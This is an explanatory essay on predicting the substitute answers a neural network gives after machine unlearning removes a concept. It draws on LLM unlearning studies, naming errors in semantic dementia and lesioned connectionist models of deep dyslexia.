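# Predicting what a neural network does instead after a concept or capability is removed

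## What it means to remove a concept, and what can take its place

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data, a concept or a capability. Developers use it when a model has learned copyrighted books, private facts about real people, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The usual test is whether the model still produces the unwanted material. But a neural network still computes an output for every input after the removal, so it has to produce something else in place of that material.

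*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) describes an early example, in which about one GPU-hour of training made Meta's Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books. The original model continued the prompt "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, while the altered model continued it with "a talking cat and a dragon". When the prompt instead had Harry going back to class and seeing his best friends, the altered model named them "Sarah and Emily". Asked who Harry Potter is, it replied that he is a British actor, writer and director.

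These replies are examples of substitute behaviour, which is what a model produces after removal on inputs that used to evoke the removed concept. They are wrong but hardly random, since Sarah and Emily could be somebody's school friends and a talking cat could appear in a children's fantasy. A natural guess is that the substitute comes from the removed concept's semantic neighbours, the concepts close to it in meaning, so that a network without "zebra" would say "horse". If so, one could look up the neighbours beforehand and roughly predict what the altered model will do.

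### Probabilities and distances

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token $i$ in its vocabulary it computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities sum to one, so when one token loses probability, other tokens gain it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "Ron" 60%, "Hermione" 39% and everything else 1%. Lowering the logit for "Ron" until its probability is practically zero, without changing the other logits, raises "Hermione" to 97.5% and everything else to 2.5%. The remaining tokens gain probability in proportion to what they already had. Eldan and Russinovich gave much the same reason for not simply penalising "Ron". The original model put nearly all its probability on the two names, so the penalty would make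 "Hermione" the top answer. An image classifier works the same way, with a fixed list of classes in place of the vocabulary.

Real training never changes one logit alone, because the same weights produce all of them, so the proportional rule is only a first guess. Eldan and Russinovich trained their model towards continuations that would suit someone who had never read the Harry Potter books. After "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 22% to zero over 120 training steps, while the probability of "the", a generic word that isn't close in meaning to "magic", rose from 9% to 57%.

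Measuring who the neighbours are takes a notion of distance. Between the input and the logits, a network computes a series of internal representations, each a long list of numbers, or vector. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) writes the whole network as $f(x) = g(h(x))$, where $h(x)$ is the representation in the second-to-last layer and $g$ is the prediction head that turns it into an output. Inputs with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, and the standard measure of this is the cosine of the angle between them:

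$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, use it to find the knowledge that an unlearning method is most likely to damage. They score each question they want to keep by its highest cosine similarity with any question they want the model to forget, and take the 40 with the highest scores. Their vectors come from a separate sentence-encoding model, which is convenient, but the questions it places closest together may not be the closest in the model being changed, or the ones a person would pick.

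### Ways to remove something

- A developer can leave the data out of training altogether, which for a large existing model means an expensive fresh start.
- Training answers down (gradient ascent is the basic form) reverses the usual training step, so that the unwanted answers become less probable.
- Disrupting representations pushes the internal vectors for the unwanted inputs towards random directions, so that later layers have little to work with.
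- Redirection trains the model to treat the removed concept as another one that the developer has picked, the anchor concept; Eldan and Russinovich, for instance, took the model's own continuations of passages in which "Jon" had replaced "Harry".
- A lesion, also called an ablation, disables part of the network or adds noise to it without any further training.

*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, sorts methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or only suppress it. It reports growing evidence that many methods intended to remove knowledge work more like those that suppress it. This matters for predicting substitutes because an old answer that is still in the network can influence the new one.

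### The retrained reference model

The forget set contains the examples that a model is trained to unlearn, and the retain set contains those on which its behaviour should stay the same. The usual standard for success is a reference model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Ren and colleagues use three probability distributions over outputs: $p_0$ for the original model, $p^*$ for the ideally unlearned (retrained) model, and $p_u$ for the model that the unlearning procedure produces. The aim is to minimise the distance between $p_u$ and $p^*$.

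$p^*$ describes what the model would do had it never learned the material, and $p_u$ describes what it does now. They differ because the unlearned network first learned the material and was then trained away from it. Cong and colleagues give an example from TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. One question asks for a book by Xin Lee Williams with the same theme as "The Town That Drowned". The original model answered "The Village That Vanished", and the retrained model made up "The Drowned Cathedral". A model unlearned by gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while still training on the retain set, answered "The Village That Crumbled". The retrained model's answer seems to draw on the title in the question, while the unlearned model's seems to draw on the answer it was supposed to lose.

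The gap also appears across many questions. Cong and colleagues had a language model rate, from 0 to 5, how far answers to 200 forget-set questions were in meaning from the originals. The retrained model scored 4.6. A model unlearned with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler method related to gradient ascent, scored 2.8. So a forecast that is accurate for one of these models may be wrong for the other.

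The retrained model is also an awkward standard because it may still answer correctly. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset of shapes from which someone withdraws one star and two circles. A model retrained on the rest still gets the two circles right, because plenty of other circles remain, but gets the star wrong, because there are fewer other stars. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found the same on TOFU, where the retrained model often correctly answered questions it had never seen, including some whose answers seem hard to guess.

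Triantafillou and colleagues conclude that researchers confuse two reference models. One is trained without the listed examples, and the other without any example of the concept. The second is the right comparison for anyone who wants dangerous knowledge gone, but it is harder to get because nobody can list every example of a behaviour in a web-sized dataset. For something as general as edge detection in images, there may be no sensible set of examples to leave out, and then the question of what the model would do without it has no clear answer.

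A network that has unlearned a concept can match a retrained network in its outputs but still differ from it internally. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) reports that, in tests on an image classifier with 100 classes, the method whose accuracies came closest to retraining had the largest mismatch with it in internal features on the forget set. A forecast of substitutes based on internal distances should therefore use distances measured in the network at hand, not in a retrained one.

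### What can come out instead

Published examples of substitute behaviour fall into roughly six types. Besides the studies already mentioned, the table draws on two that used TOFU. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers ordinary language models, and *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (Garber and Tirer, 2026) covers masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out words in any order instead of writing from left to right.

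| Type of substitute | Answer to forget | Answer after unlearning | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same content reworded | Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in English, for a global audience | "She mainly writes in English." | Li and colleagues |
| Semantic neighbour | The author born in Seoul is Ji-Yeon Park | Ji-Ho Lee | Garber and Tirer |
| More general answer | The author won the Prix Goncourt | "a major literary prize" | Cong and colleagues |
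| Unrelated answer | Ron and Hermione went to the Gryffindor common room | They went to the park to play basketball | Eldan and Russinovich |
| Refusal or omission | Rajeev Majumdar, born in Dhaka | An empty answer | Garber and Tirer |
| Gibberish | The parents were a mechanic and a florist | "always always always", and so on | Li and colleagues |

These categories can overlap. The model that turned the Prix Goncourt into "a major literary prize" went on to name the winning book correctly, so a single sentence held both a more general answer and a leak. One garbled reply in Garber and Tirer's study also contained a leak, the words "in Seoul, South Korea" among stray digits. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses an automated judge that counts a reply as gibberish if any part of it is incoherent, even when the rest is right, but never counts a refusal or a vague answer that makes sense.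 Separating a neighbour from an unrelated answer is harder because almost any two things are related in some way, so a researcher has to fix the cut-off before seeing the answers.

The removal method seems to strongly affect which type of replacement appears. In the TOFU examples in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), most of the comparison methods produced gibberish on the forget set, while most of those that train a model to decline gave stock replies such as "I'm not sure about that topic." Knowing the concept's neighbours would not have helped predict that difference.

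Researchers also disagree about which substitute they want. Garber and Tirer prefer an empty answer, because a fluent wrong one is hard to spot and may mislead readers. *BLADE* (2026) defends its method's occasional strings of non-words on similar grounds. Li and colleagues want fluent, logical replies whatever their content, because a model that prints "always" for a whole page makes users doubt everything else it writes. The retrained reference model behaves more as Li and colleagues want, since it often invents an answer in good English when it lacks the fact.

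### Spillover

Spillover is a change in concepts or behaviours that the removal was not meant to affect. It can look exactly like substitute behaviour. Cong and colleagues asked several unlearned models about Jaime Vasquez, an invented true-crime author in the retain set. The NPO model gave the answer "fiction". This is a more general answer of the kind in the table, but nobody had tried to remove anything about Vasquez. Spillover also affects real-world facts. Among the models that Garber and Tirer compared, two attributed *The Picture of Dorian Gray* to Edgar Allan Poe, and three gave Saudi Arabia as the country Iraq invaded in 1990.

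Refusals can also spread to neighbouring topics. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained a model to answer "No idea" on certain topics, then asked it 4,000 questions about neighbouring topics it was meant to keep. Refusals and fragments of refusals made up 4.2% of the replies, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for questions about space missions to 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

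Substitute behaviour and spillover occur on different inputs. Substitute behaviour occurs on inputs that call for the removed concept, and the question is which other concept determines the answer. Spillover is a change in the network's answers to inputs that call for other concepts. Semantic distance might predict either, both or neither. A network without "zebra" could call zebras horses and still recognise every horse, or it could become worse at recognising horses and give no answer for zebras.

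### Three strengths of prediction

The hypothesis, then, is that the substitute comes from the concepts that were closest to the removed one before the removal. It can be right to different degrees:

- **The kind of substitute.** One can say in advance whether the model will name a neighbour, refuse, or break down into gibberish.
- **The neighbourhood.** One can say which group of concepts the answer will come from, such as other hoofed animals or other Taiwanese authors.
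- **The exact substitute.** One can say "horse", and horse it is.

The TOFU answers that Cong and colleagues print illustrate the difference. One question asked for the leadership writer born in Taipei on a certain date, and the answer to forget was Hsiao Yun-Hwa. Models that lost the full name answered Wei Yu-Lan, Yu-Lin Chen, Hsiao Lin-Ying and Chien-Ming Lin, and the retrained model answered Chien-Ming Li. It was easy to foresee that the models would give another Chinese name, but not which one.

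But the neighbourhood may have come from the question, which mentioned Taipei. Another question about the same author mentioned only leadership, a father who is a civil engineer, and books in English. For that question, the same four unlearned models produced Mei-Ling Chang, Hsiao Yu-Hsuan, Priya Ramaswamy and Anita Rao, and the retrained model produced Roshni Rahman. The removed author and that author's neighbours were the same for both questions, yet two of the four unlearned models switched from Chinese names to South Asian ones. These few examples were picked for display, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that a fair test has to measure the neighbours before the removal and then check whether they predict the answer better than the wording of the question does.

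## The naming errors of people who are losing word meanings

Some brain diseases gradually remove concepts, and neurologists have long recorded what patients say instead. The clearest case is semantic dementia, in which the front (anterior) parts of both temporal lobes waste away over several years and the patient loses the meanings of words and objects. *Rethinking anomia across the frontotemporal dementia spectrum* (2026) also uses the disease's newer name, semantic variant primary progressive aphasia.

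*Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory* (Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues, 2004) describes patients who lose word meanings but still speak fluently and grammatically, see normally, have good recognition memory and know where they are. Poor eyesight or general confusion therefore can't explain most of their mistakes. Unlike unlearning, which can target "zebra" alone, the disease always damages many concepts at once.

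Picture naming is a simple way to see what takes the place of a lost concept. The patient still needs the concept to name the picture, and the examiner can compare the answer with the right word. *Vocabulary relearning in semantic dementia* (Hoffman, Clarke and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem as one of knowing words rather than finding them. In its example, answers lose detail as the disease advances, and a swan is called a "duck", then a "bird", then an "animal". "Duck" is a coordinate error, the name of another member of the same category. "Bird" and "animal" are superordinate errors, the names of wider categories. Giving no name at all is an omission.

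*Frontotemporal dementias* (2010), a clinical review, has an example that fits the neighbour hypothesis almost perfectly. Patients who can still name a cat, a dog and a horse may call a tiger "cat" and a zebra "horse", or just say "animal". But examples in a review are chosen to be clear, and the counts from naming tests fit the hypothesis less closely.

### How the errors change as the disease advances

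Rogers and colleagues (2004) showed 15 patients 48 line drawings, half of animals (birds, water creatures and land animals) and half of artefacts (household objects, vehicles and musical instruments). Most patients came back several times over some years, and one had ten sessions, which made 57 sessions in all. The researchers divided the sessions into four groups by the number of drawings named correctly, so a patient could change groups as the disease advanced. They treated each session as independent, which gives more weight to the patients who came most often.

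They sorted the wrong answers into four types. A superordinate error was correct but too general. A semantic error was the name of something else in the same domain, either another animal or another artefact. A cross-domain error was a name from the other domain. Everything else counted as an omission, and in nearly all of these cases the patient gave no name, sometimes after trying to describe the object. Their "semantic error" is broader than a coordinate error, because it would include calling a violin a "kettle".

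As accuracy fell from group to group, omissions made up a growing share of responses. The share of superordinate errors also grew, but less. Semantic errors rose at first and then declined, with the worst group making fewer than the group before it. Cross-domain errors were rare throughout. Patients are therefore most likely to give a neighbour's name in the middle of the disease. This makes sense because a patient can call a zebra a "horse" only while the word "horse" is still available, and patients eventually lose that word too. Rogers and colleagues (2004) produced a similar pattern in a small artificial network by removing its connections.

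The best source for how common each type of error is is Snowden, Harris and colleagues (2019), *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia*. They gave 32 patients with semantic dementia a 40-picture naming test on which healthy people score close to full marks. The patients named 16 pictures correctly on average. The table gives the average share of each type of error for the 31 patients in the error analysis.

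| Type of answer | Example | Average share of errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission, or a vague or irrelevant reply | "don't know" | 27.0% |
| Association, description or gesture | "when it rains" for an umbrella | 26.9% |
| Coordinate error | "dog" for a rabbit | 23.4% |
| Acceptable alternative | "coat" for a jacket | 13.3% |
| Superordinate error | "animal" for a rabbit | 7.5% |
| Visual mistake | "hat" for a mushroom | 2.0% |

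So someone who always predicted another member of the category would have been wrong about more than three quarters of these errors. Excluding the acceptable alternatives, which are hardly errors, raises the share of coordinate errors only to about 27%. Patients also varied widely, so knowing that someone has semantic dementia doesn't tell you much about which type of error that person will make most. The standard deviation was 19.5 percentage points for coordinate errors and 18.2 for omissions, and the number of errors ranged from 3 to all 40.

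Coordinate errors, such as calling a rabbit "dog", aren't specific to semantic dementia. Snowden and colleagues gave the same test to patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, which mainly affects conduct and planning. Coordinate errors made up 25.0% of these patients' errors, about the same share as in semantic dementia. The groups differed in their shares of omissions and superordinate errors, which were 12.7% and 2.9% in the behavioural variant. Patients with the behavioural variant made far fewer errors in total (7 on average, against 24), so they also made fewer coordinate errors.

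The kind of object helps predict the type of error. Rogers and colleagues reasoned that because animals share many features, a lost animal has many close neighbours that could supply a wrong name, while a lost artefact has fewer. They therefore expected more wrong names for animals and more omissions for artefacts, and found both in the patients. Their forecast was based on semantic distance, but it used the number of close neighbours rather than which neighbour is closest.

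### Typical and familiar things keep their names

A horse is a more typical animal than a jellyfish, and it is also more familiar to most people. Typicality and familiarity usually go together, so if a patient can name horses but not jellyfish, either may be the reason. Rogers, Patterson and colleagues (2015), in *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, built a test of 86 pictures to separate the two. One part has 16 sets of three things that people rate as equally familiar, but one is highly typical of its category, one moderately typical and one atypical. The other part has 22 pairs of things of the same kind, such as cheddar and brie or lion and panther, with one more familiar than the other.

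They compared 15 patients with semantic dementia, ten of whom did the naming task, with ten patients with semantic aphasia. Semantic aphasia follows a stroke in the left frontal lobe or where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet. These patients also fail tests of word and picture meaning, but the researchers argue that the stroke left their knowledge in place and damaged the system that selects what is relevant at the moment. Twelve healthy people of similar age and education served as controls.

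The healthy controls named atypical things slightly better than typical ones. Patients with semantic dementia named typical things better, although the typical and atypical items were equally familiar. Typicality made no difference to the patients with semantic aphasia. The effect was statistically clear in the milder half of the semantic dementia group, but that half had only five people, and the direct comparison between the two diseases just missed the usual threshold for significance. *Penguins don't fly* (2013) also found that people with aphasia in general name typical things better. The result for semantic dementia is therefore better supported than the absence of an effect in semantic aphasia.

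*The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality* (2019) explains why the names of typical things would survive damage. The representation of a typical bird resembles those of many other birds, so if damage shifts it a little, the result is often still close enough to produce the right name. The same shift is more likely to prevent correct naming of an atypical bird. The review also reports that briefly suppressing the anterior temporal lobe with magnetic stimulation slows the naming of atypical things but not of typical ones.

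Typicality also affected the type of error. In the 2015 study, the milder patients with semantic dementia most often gave no answer to atypical pictures, while overly general names were more common for typical and moderately typical ones. If a patient said "bird", the examiner asked what kind it was and recorded a superordinate error only if the patient couldn't say, so these general names weren't just a casual way of speaking.

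Patients in both groups also named the familiar member of a pair, such as the lion, more often than the unfamiliar one. On an earlier test of everyday names, the same stroke patients named about a third of both the familiar and the unfamiliar objects, whereas patients with semantic dementia did much better on the familiar ones. *Naming in semantic dementia* (1998) reports that word frequency and the age at which people learn a word also predict which names patients retain.

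In *"Pre-semantic" cognition revisited*, Jefferies, Rogers and colleagues found the same bias towards the typical in seven tasks other than naming, including reading aloud, forming past tenses, spelling and copying pictures from memory. Patients with semantic dementia did worse on atypical items in all of them, and tended to treat those items as if they were typical. Pronouncing "pint" to rhyme with "mint" would be an example. Here, a general pattern that fits most cases replaces the correct response, and no single neighbouring word need be involved.

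### How far the confusion reaches

If semantic distance determines what patients confuse, they should make fewer mistakes as the alternatives get further from the right answer. Rogers and colleagues (2004) tested this with two severely impaired patients, who heard a word such as "duck" and chose between two pictures. The wrong picture showed a close neighbour (a penguin), a more distant animal (a goat) or something unrelated (a trumpet). Both patients did worst with close neighbours, better with distant animals and best with unrelated objects. So when someone else supplies the alternatives, semantic distance predicts fairly well which ones patients will mistake for the right answer.

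In *Coherent concepts are computed in the anterior temporal lobes*, Lambon Ralph, Sage and colleagues (2010) let six patients choose more freely, asking them to pick all the examples of each concept from a set of pictures. The set for "cat" included a Burmese cat and a hairless sphynx. It also included a chihuahua, which has much in common with a typical cat, less similar things such as a mink, and unrelated things such as a train.

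The patients chose exactly the right pictures on 41% of trials. On 22% their only mistake was including things that didn't belong, on 19% it was leaving out things that did, and on 18% they made both mistakes about the same concept. Every patient made both mistakes together on some trials, including lookalikes and leaving out real but unusual members. Even the best of the six was worse than the controls at rejecting lookalikes. But none of them had difficulty rejecting the unrelated pictures, so they weren't choosing at random.

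This makes the boundary of a damaged concept harder to describe than if it simply shrank or grew. The patients' choices suggest that they had come to rely on visual resemblance, whereas a distance based on category membership would put a sphynx closer to other cats than a chihuahua is. Patients also seemed to include too much before they began to leave things out, but the researchers warn against reading much into this, since the healthy controls found the lookalikes slightly harder too.

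Fruit shows even more clearly that the choice of distance matters. In another test, Rogers and colleagues (2004) had patients sort pictures into living and man-made things, and then into narrower groups. Patients usually find the broad division easier, because they keep general knowledge longest. The researchers expected fruit to be an exception, because it shares general properties with animals but looks more like small household objects. The most severely impaired patients scored at or below chance when sorting pictures of fruit as living or man-made, but made no mistakes when the choice was between land animals, air creatures, and fruits and vegetables. The label "living" may explain part of this, since an apple in a bowl isn't obviously living. Still, a prediction from biology that a damaged "apple" would drift towards the animals would have been wrong.

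A patient who has lost "zebra" can still see four legs and a mane in the drawing, and those features alone could lead to "horse", without any influence from neighbouring concepts in memory. The questions about invented authors had the same difficulty, because the mention of Taipei could by itself have prompted a Chinese name.

The drawing experiment in the same study helps to separate the two. Three patients drew 56 animals and artefacts in three ways: while looking at a picture, from memory after counting to 15, and after hearing only the name. The researchers compared each drawing with those of four healthy people and looked for features that were missing or didn't belong, such as four legs on a swan. The patients copied the pictures well, so they were able to draw. When they heard only the name, they had no visible legs or manes to prompt them, but they still added features that the object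 doesn't have. The neighbours therefore seem to have an influence of their own, though three patients is a small sample.

When patients added features to their drawings, they were most likely to add one that most members of the whole domain share, less likely to add one that belongs only to the narrower category, and least likely to add a distinctive one. The drawings look more like a generic animal than like the swan's nearest neighbour. If patients had simply swapped the swan for that neighbour, we would expect some of the neighbour's distinctive features to appear. This suggests that the replacement often comes from the middle of the category, which would also explain why superordinate names last so long.

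### When the knowledge survives but retrieval fails

Jefferies and Lambon Ralph (2006), in *Semantic impairment in stroke aphasia versus semantic dementia*, gave the same tests to stroke patients with semantic aphasia and to patients with semantic dementia. The two groups scored about the same but made different errors. Compared with the dementia patients, those with semantic aphasia more often gave an associated word, such as "nuts" for a squirrel, and less often gave no answer. Nuts and squirrels belong to different categories, so nobody could have predicted this reply from a list of similar animals.

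Jackson, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *The Nature and Neural Correlates of Semantic Association versus Conceptual Similarity*, say that patients with semantic dementia rarely, if ever, make errors like calling a squirrel "nuts". Their explanation is that this error requires detailed knowledge of squirrels. Someone who now knows only that a squirrel is a small furry animal can say "animal" or name a different animal, but no longer knows what connects squirrels with nuts.

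This seems to conflict with Snowden and colleagues' count of 26.9% associative answers in semantic dementia. Most of the conflict probably comes from definitions. Their count included descriptions of what an object does and gestures such as a hammering movement, many of which other researchers would class as descriptions. But one of their examples is "in Australia" for a kangaroo, which is a fairly specific fact. So it would be too strong to say that patients with semantic dementia have lost all their associations, though they rarely replace a name with a single associated word.

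Other differences support the view that semantic aphasia is a failure of retrieval. Rogers and colleagues (2015), summarising earlier work, report that patients with semantic dementia tend to fail on the same concepts from one test to the next, while patients with semantic aphasia are less consistent. A helpful cue often lets patients with semantic aphasia find the word, and a misleading one makes them do worse, but neither has much effect in semantic dementia. *Naming and Knowing Revisited* (2019) describes the same inconsistency in aphasia after stroke more generally, where a patient may call a dog "doll" on one trial and name it correctly on another. Even the best prediction of such a patient's wrong answer would be correct on only some trials.

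Patients with semantic dementia and those with semantic aphasia differed most when they had one minute to list members of a category. The patients with semantic dementia listed few words, but only about 5% of their answers were wrong or repeated, close to the 3% for healthy people. In semantic aphasia, the rate was 35% for broad categories such as animals and 44% for narrow ones such as birds. One stroke patient, asked for birds, said "parrot, monkey, koala, cat, dog". Most of these words are related to the one before, but only the first is a bird.

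Researchers still disagree about where the brain handles word meaning, but the difference in naming errors holds either way. According to one theory, the anterior temporal lobe stores similarities, such as dog and wolf, and a region further back stores associations, such as dog and bone. Jackson and colleagues scanned 24 healthy people while they judged both kinds of relation and found no difference in activity after accounting for how hard the judgements were. They conclude that a single system handles both. Snowden and colleagues reject the idea that the anterior temporal lobe is a central hub for meaning, because their patients' understanding of words depended more on damage further back.

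The comparison may help show whether a method has removed knowledge from an artificial network or only suppressed it. A model that answers with a specific associated fact, like the stroke patient's "nuts", probably still retains some of the knowledge the method was meant to remove. A vague or generic answer is weaker evidence either way, because a model can learn to give vague answers about information it still retains.

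### Recently practised words

Hoffman and colleagues tried to teach lost words back to three women with semantic dementia. In the first of their two studies, each woman practised naming 50 drawings that she had failed to name on two earlier tests, for about 20 minutes every weekday over three weeks. Two of them, MB and JW, could name almost all of the drawings by the third week. The third, whose disease was more severe, could name only about a quarter, and could name none of them a week later. Practice hardly helped with drawings they hadn't practised. In 100 attempts each over several follow-up sessions, MB named none of these and JW named one.

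After the training, MB and JW began to make a new kind of mistake, answering with another of the practised words. They called celery "artichoke" and a lizard "gorilla". The wrong word usually named something in the right category, but often something that didn't look much like the object in the picture. A gorilla is an animal, for example, but many animals are closer to a lizard. It seems that three weeks of practice had made "gorilla" so easy to produce that it could come out in place of a better word. The women made these mistakes mostly on drawings they had practised and much less on the others.

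In the second study, MB and JW practised naming colour photographs, and the researchers later showed them objects that looked similar but had different names, much as earlier work had paired a teapot with a kettle. JW used the practised name for only about 10% to 20% of these lookalikes. MB did so more often, especially for words she had practised with three different photographs instead of one. She had named five of the lookalikes correctly before the training but called them by the practised word afterwards. This resembles spillover, but it came from strengthening a neighbouring word rather than removing one. MB also understood words less well than JW, which may be why she had more trouble telling which objects a relearned name did not apply to.

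These results come close to an experiment on which word replaces a lost one, since the researchers chose which words to strengthen and then saw those words appear as errors. A ranking of celery's neighbours made before the training might well have included artichoke, but only someone who had seen the practice list would have had a good reason to pick it. However, there were only two successful learners, and the training may also have changed which concepts lay close together in their minds, so it isn't certain that availability alone caused the errors.

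Ordinary naming errors also seem to depend on more than closeness in meaning. Patients extend familiar and typical names to neighbouring concepts, and Rogers and colleagues (2004) give "dog" for pigs, goats and sheep as the standard example. If only closeness mattered, patients should call dogs "sheep" about as readily as they call sheep "dog", because the distance is the same in both directions. Predicting the exact word would require knowing how available each candidate is, as well as how close it is to the target. For a patient who has lost "goat", the most familiar farm animal or pet might be as good a guess as the most similar animal.

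In one test in the 2015 study, patients matched a word to one of seven pictures, while the researchers varied how close the six wrong pictures were to the right one and how familiar the right one was. Both affected accuracy, but closeness had less influence and familiarity had more on patients with semantic dementia than on the stroke patients. Patients in that test chose from the pictures they were given, whereas in free naming they have to come up with a word themselves. These studies sorted the wrong words from free naming into types without checking each one against a ranking of neighbours made in advance, so they don't show how often the nearest neighbour would have been a better prediction than the most familiar member of the category.

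## Why damaged networks answer with a neighbour

Since the 1980s, psychologists have trained small neural networks to read words or name objects, damaged them, and compared their errors with those of brain-damaged patients. In a network, unlike a patient's brain, they can easily measure how far apart "goat" and "dog" are, and repeat the damage a hundred times to see how often each wrong word comes up. These networks have only a few hundred units (the simple processors that stand in for neurons), so researchers can follow how a neighbour replaces the right answer.

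### How a network settles on a meaning

The best-known of these networks models deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage. People with deep dyslexia may read "river" aloud as "ocean", a semantic error, but they also read "while" as "white", a visual error. Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an Attractor Network*, asked whether damage in a single place could produce both. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, describe that network in detail and test several variations on it. It works in four steps:

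1. The spelling comes in. Each of 28 units stands for a letter in a certain position, and a word switches on the units for its letters.
2. Activity passes through 40 intermediate units to 68 meaning units. Each meaning unit stands for a feature, such as "has legs" or "found on farms", and an average word has about 15 of them. The first pattern is only roughly right.
3. The meaning units adjust one another, partly through 60 further "clean-up" units. Something that is green and found in woods is probably alive, for instance, so those two features together can switch on "living".
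4. The units update their activity seven times in all, and by the end the meaning units match the features of a known word.

A stable pattern of this kind is an attractor, and the starting patterns that lead to it make up its basin of attraction. "Cat" and "cot" look alike, so they produce similar rough patterns in step 2, although their meanings are far apart. Plaut and Shallice (1991) explain in *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* that this similarity does no harm as long as each rough pattern falls inside the basin of the correct meaning.

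Damage shifts the borders between basins. The rough pattern for "cat" may then fall inside the basin for "cot", and the clean-up steps turn it into the full meaning of "cot" rather than a blurred meaning of "cat". Hinton and Sejnowski saw this in 1986 in an even smaller network, which Plaut and Shallice also describe. Removing one intermediate unit at a time made only 1.4% of its responses wrong, but 59% of those errors were exactly the meaning of another word.

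### A small example with three words

An example with invented numbers shows why the wrong word tends to be a neighbour. Suppose a network describes things by six features, in this order: alive, four legs, mane, stripes, wheels, engine.

- zebra = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0)
- horse = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- bus = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1)

Hinton and Shallice used two rules to turn their network's output into a word. The cosine similarity between the output and the best-matching word had to be above 0.8 and at least 0.05 higher than for any other word. If the output failed either rule, they recorded an omission. Suppose that damage changes the output for a zebra to (0.9, 0.8, 0.9, *s*, 0.1, 0), where *s* is whatever is left of the stripes.

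| Output for a zebra | Cosine with zebra | Cosine with horse | Cosine with bus | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undamaged | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 | "zebra" |
| Damaged, *s* = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.04 | none |
| Damaged, *s* = 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.05 | "horse" |

Weakening the stripes feature is enough to change the network's answer from "zebra" to "horse". To change it to "bus", the damage would have to switch off four features and switch on two others. Some omissions occur for the reason shown in the middle row, where the output is still closest to "zebra" but almost as close to "horse", so the network gives neither answer.

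### Forty words in five categories

Hinton and Shallice trained their network on 40 words of three or four letters, eight in each of five categories: indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects. They then removed units or connections, or added random noise to the connection strengths (weights), at several places between spelling and meaning and inside the clean-up loop. They repeated each type of lesion ten times and tested all 40 words each time.

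They counted an error as visual if the two words shared a letter ("cot" for "cat"), semantic if they shared a category ("dog" for "cat"), and mixed if they shared both ("rat" for "cat"). With one exception, every type of lesion produced all three kinds of error more often than random guessing would. Plaut and Shallice trained the same design again and got the distribution below.

| Damaged connections | Visual | Mixed | Semantic | Unrelated |
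| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling to intermediate units | 30.3% | 36.5% | 24.6% | 8.5% |
| Intermediate to meaning units | 8.1% | 46.5% | 41.9% | 3.5% |
| Clean-up to meaning units | 6.1% | 61.2% | 32.7% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 29.9% | 6.2% | 11.8% | 52.2% |

The mixed and semantic columns together give the share of wrong words that came from the right category. That share was 61% for damage near the spelling and 88% to 94% for damage near the meaning, compared with 18% for random guessing. Plaut and Shallice compare each type of error with the unrelated errors. By that measure, the visual errors in the second row were more common than chance, though they may look rarer in the table. The damaged network made 2.3 visual errors for every unrelated one, while random guessing gives about 0.6.

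The neighbourhood of a wrong word was fairly predictable, but wrong words were rare. When Plaut and Shallice damaged 30% of the connections from the spelling units, the network got 38.1% of words right and gave a wrong word for 5.0%, leaving about 57% with no answer. Patients generally give wrong words much more often. Plaut and Shallice think this is partly because patients have a far larger vocabulary to make mistakes with.

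When the damaged network gave no answer, its output often still carried information about the word's meaning, which a test of the answers alone would have missed. After Hinton and Shallice removed all the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network named 40% of the words correctly and gave no answer for the rest. In 91.7% of these omissions, the output was closer to the average of the right category than to that of any other (chance is 20%). In 87.5%, it was closer to the right word than to the other seven in its category (chance is 12.5%). After damage nearer the spelling, both figures fell to just under half, which for the category is still more than twice chance.

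Plaut and Shallice found the same mixture of errors after replacing the response rule with a second trained network that turned meanings into speech sounds. They replaced the rule because it can only return the nearest known word or nothing, so it might have caused the result itself. They also found the mixture in five other network designs, with minor exceptions where errors were very rare.

The design did affect how often a network gave a wrong word. Two of the networks had the same training, but one had every unit in a layer connected to every unit in the next, while the other had only a quarter of those connections. With 30% of the connections from the spelling units damaged, the fully connected network gave a wrong word 31.5% of the time and the sparse one 11.8%. The fully connected network also got more words right, because its attractors were stronger. Strong attractors turn a damaged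 pattern into a complete word, either the right one or a neighbour, where a network with weaker attractors would more often give no answer.

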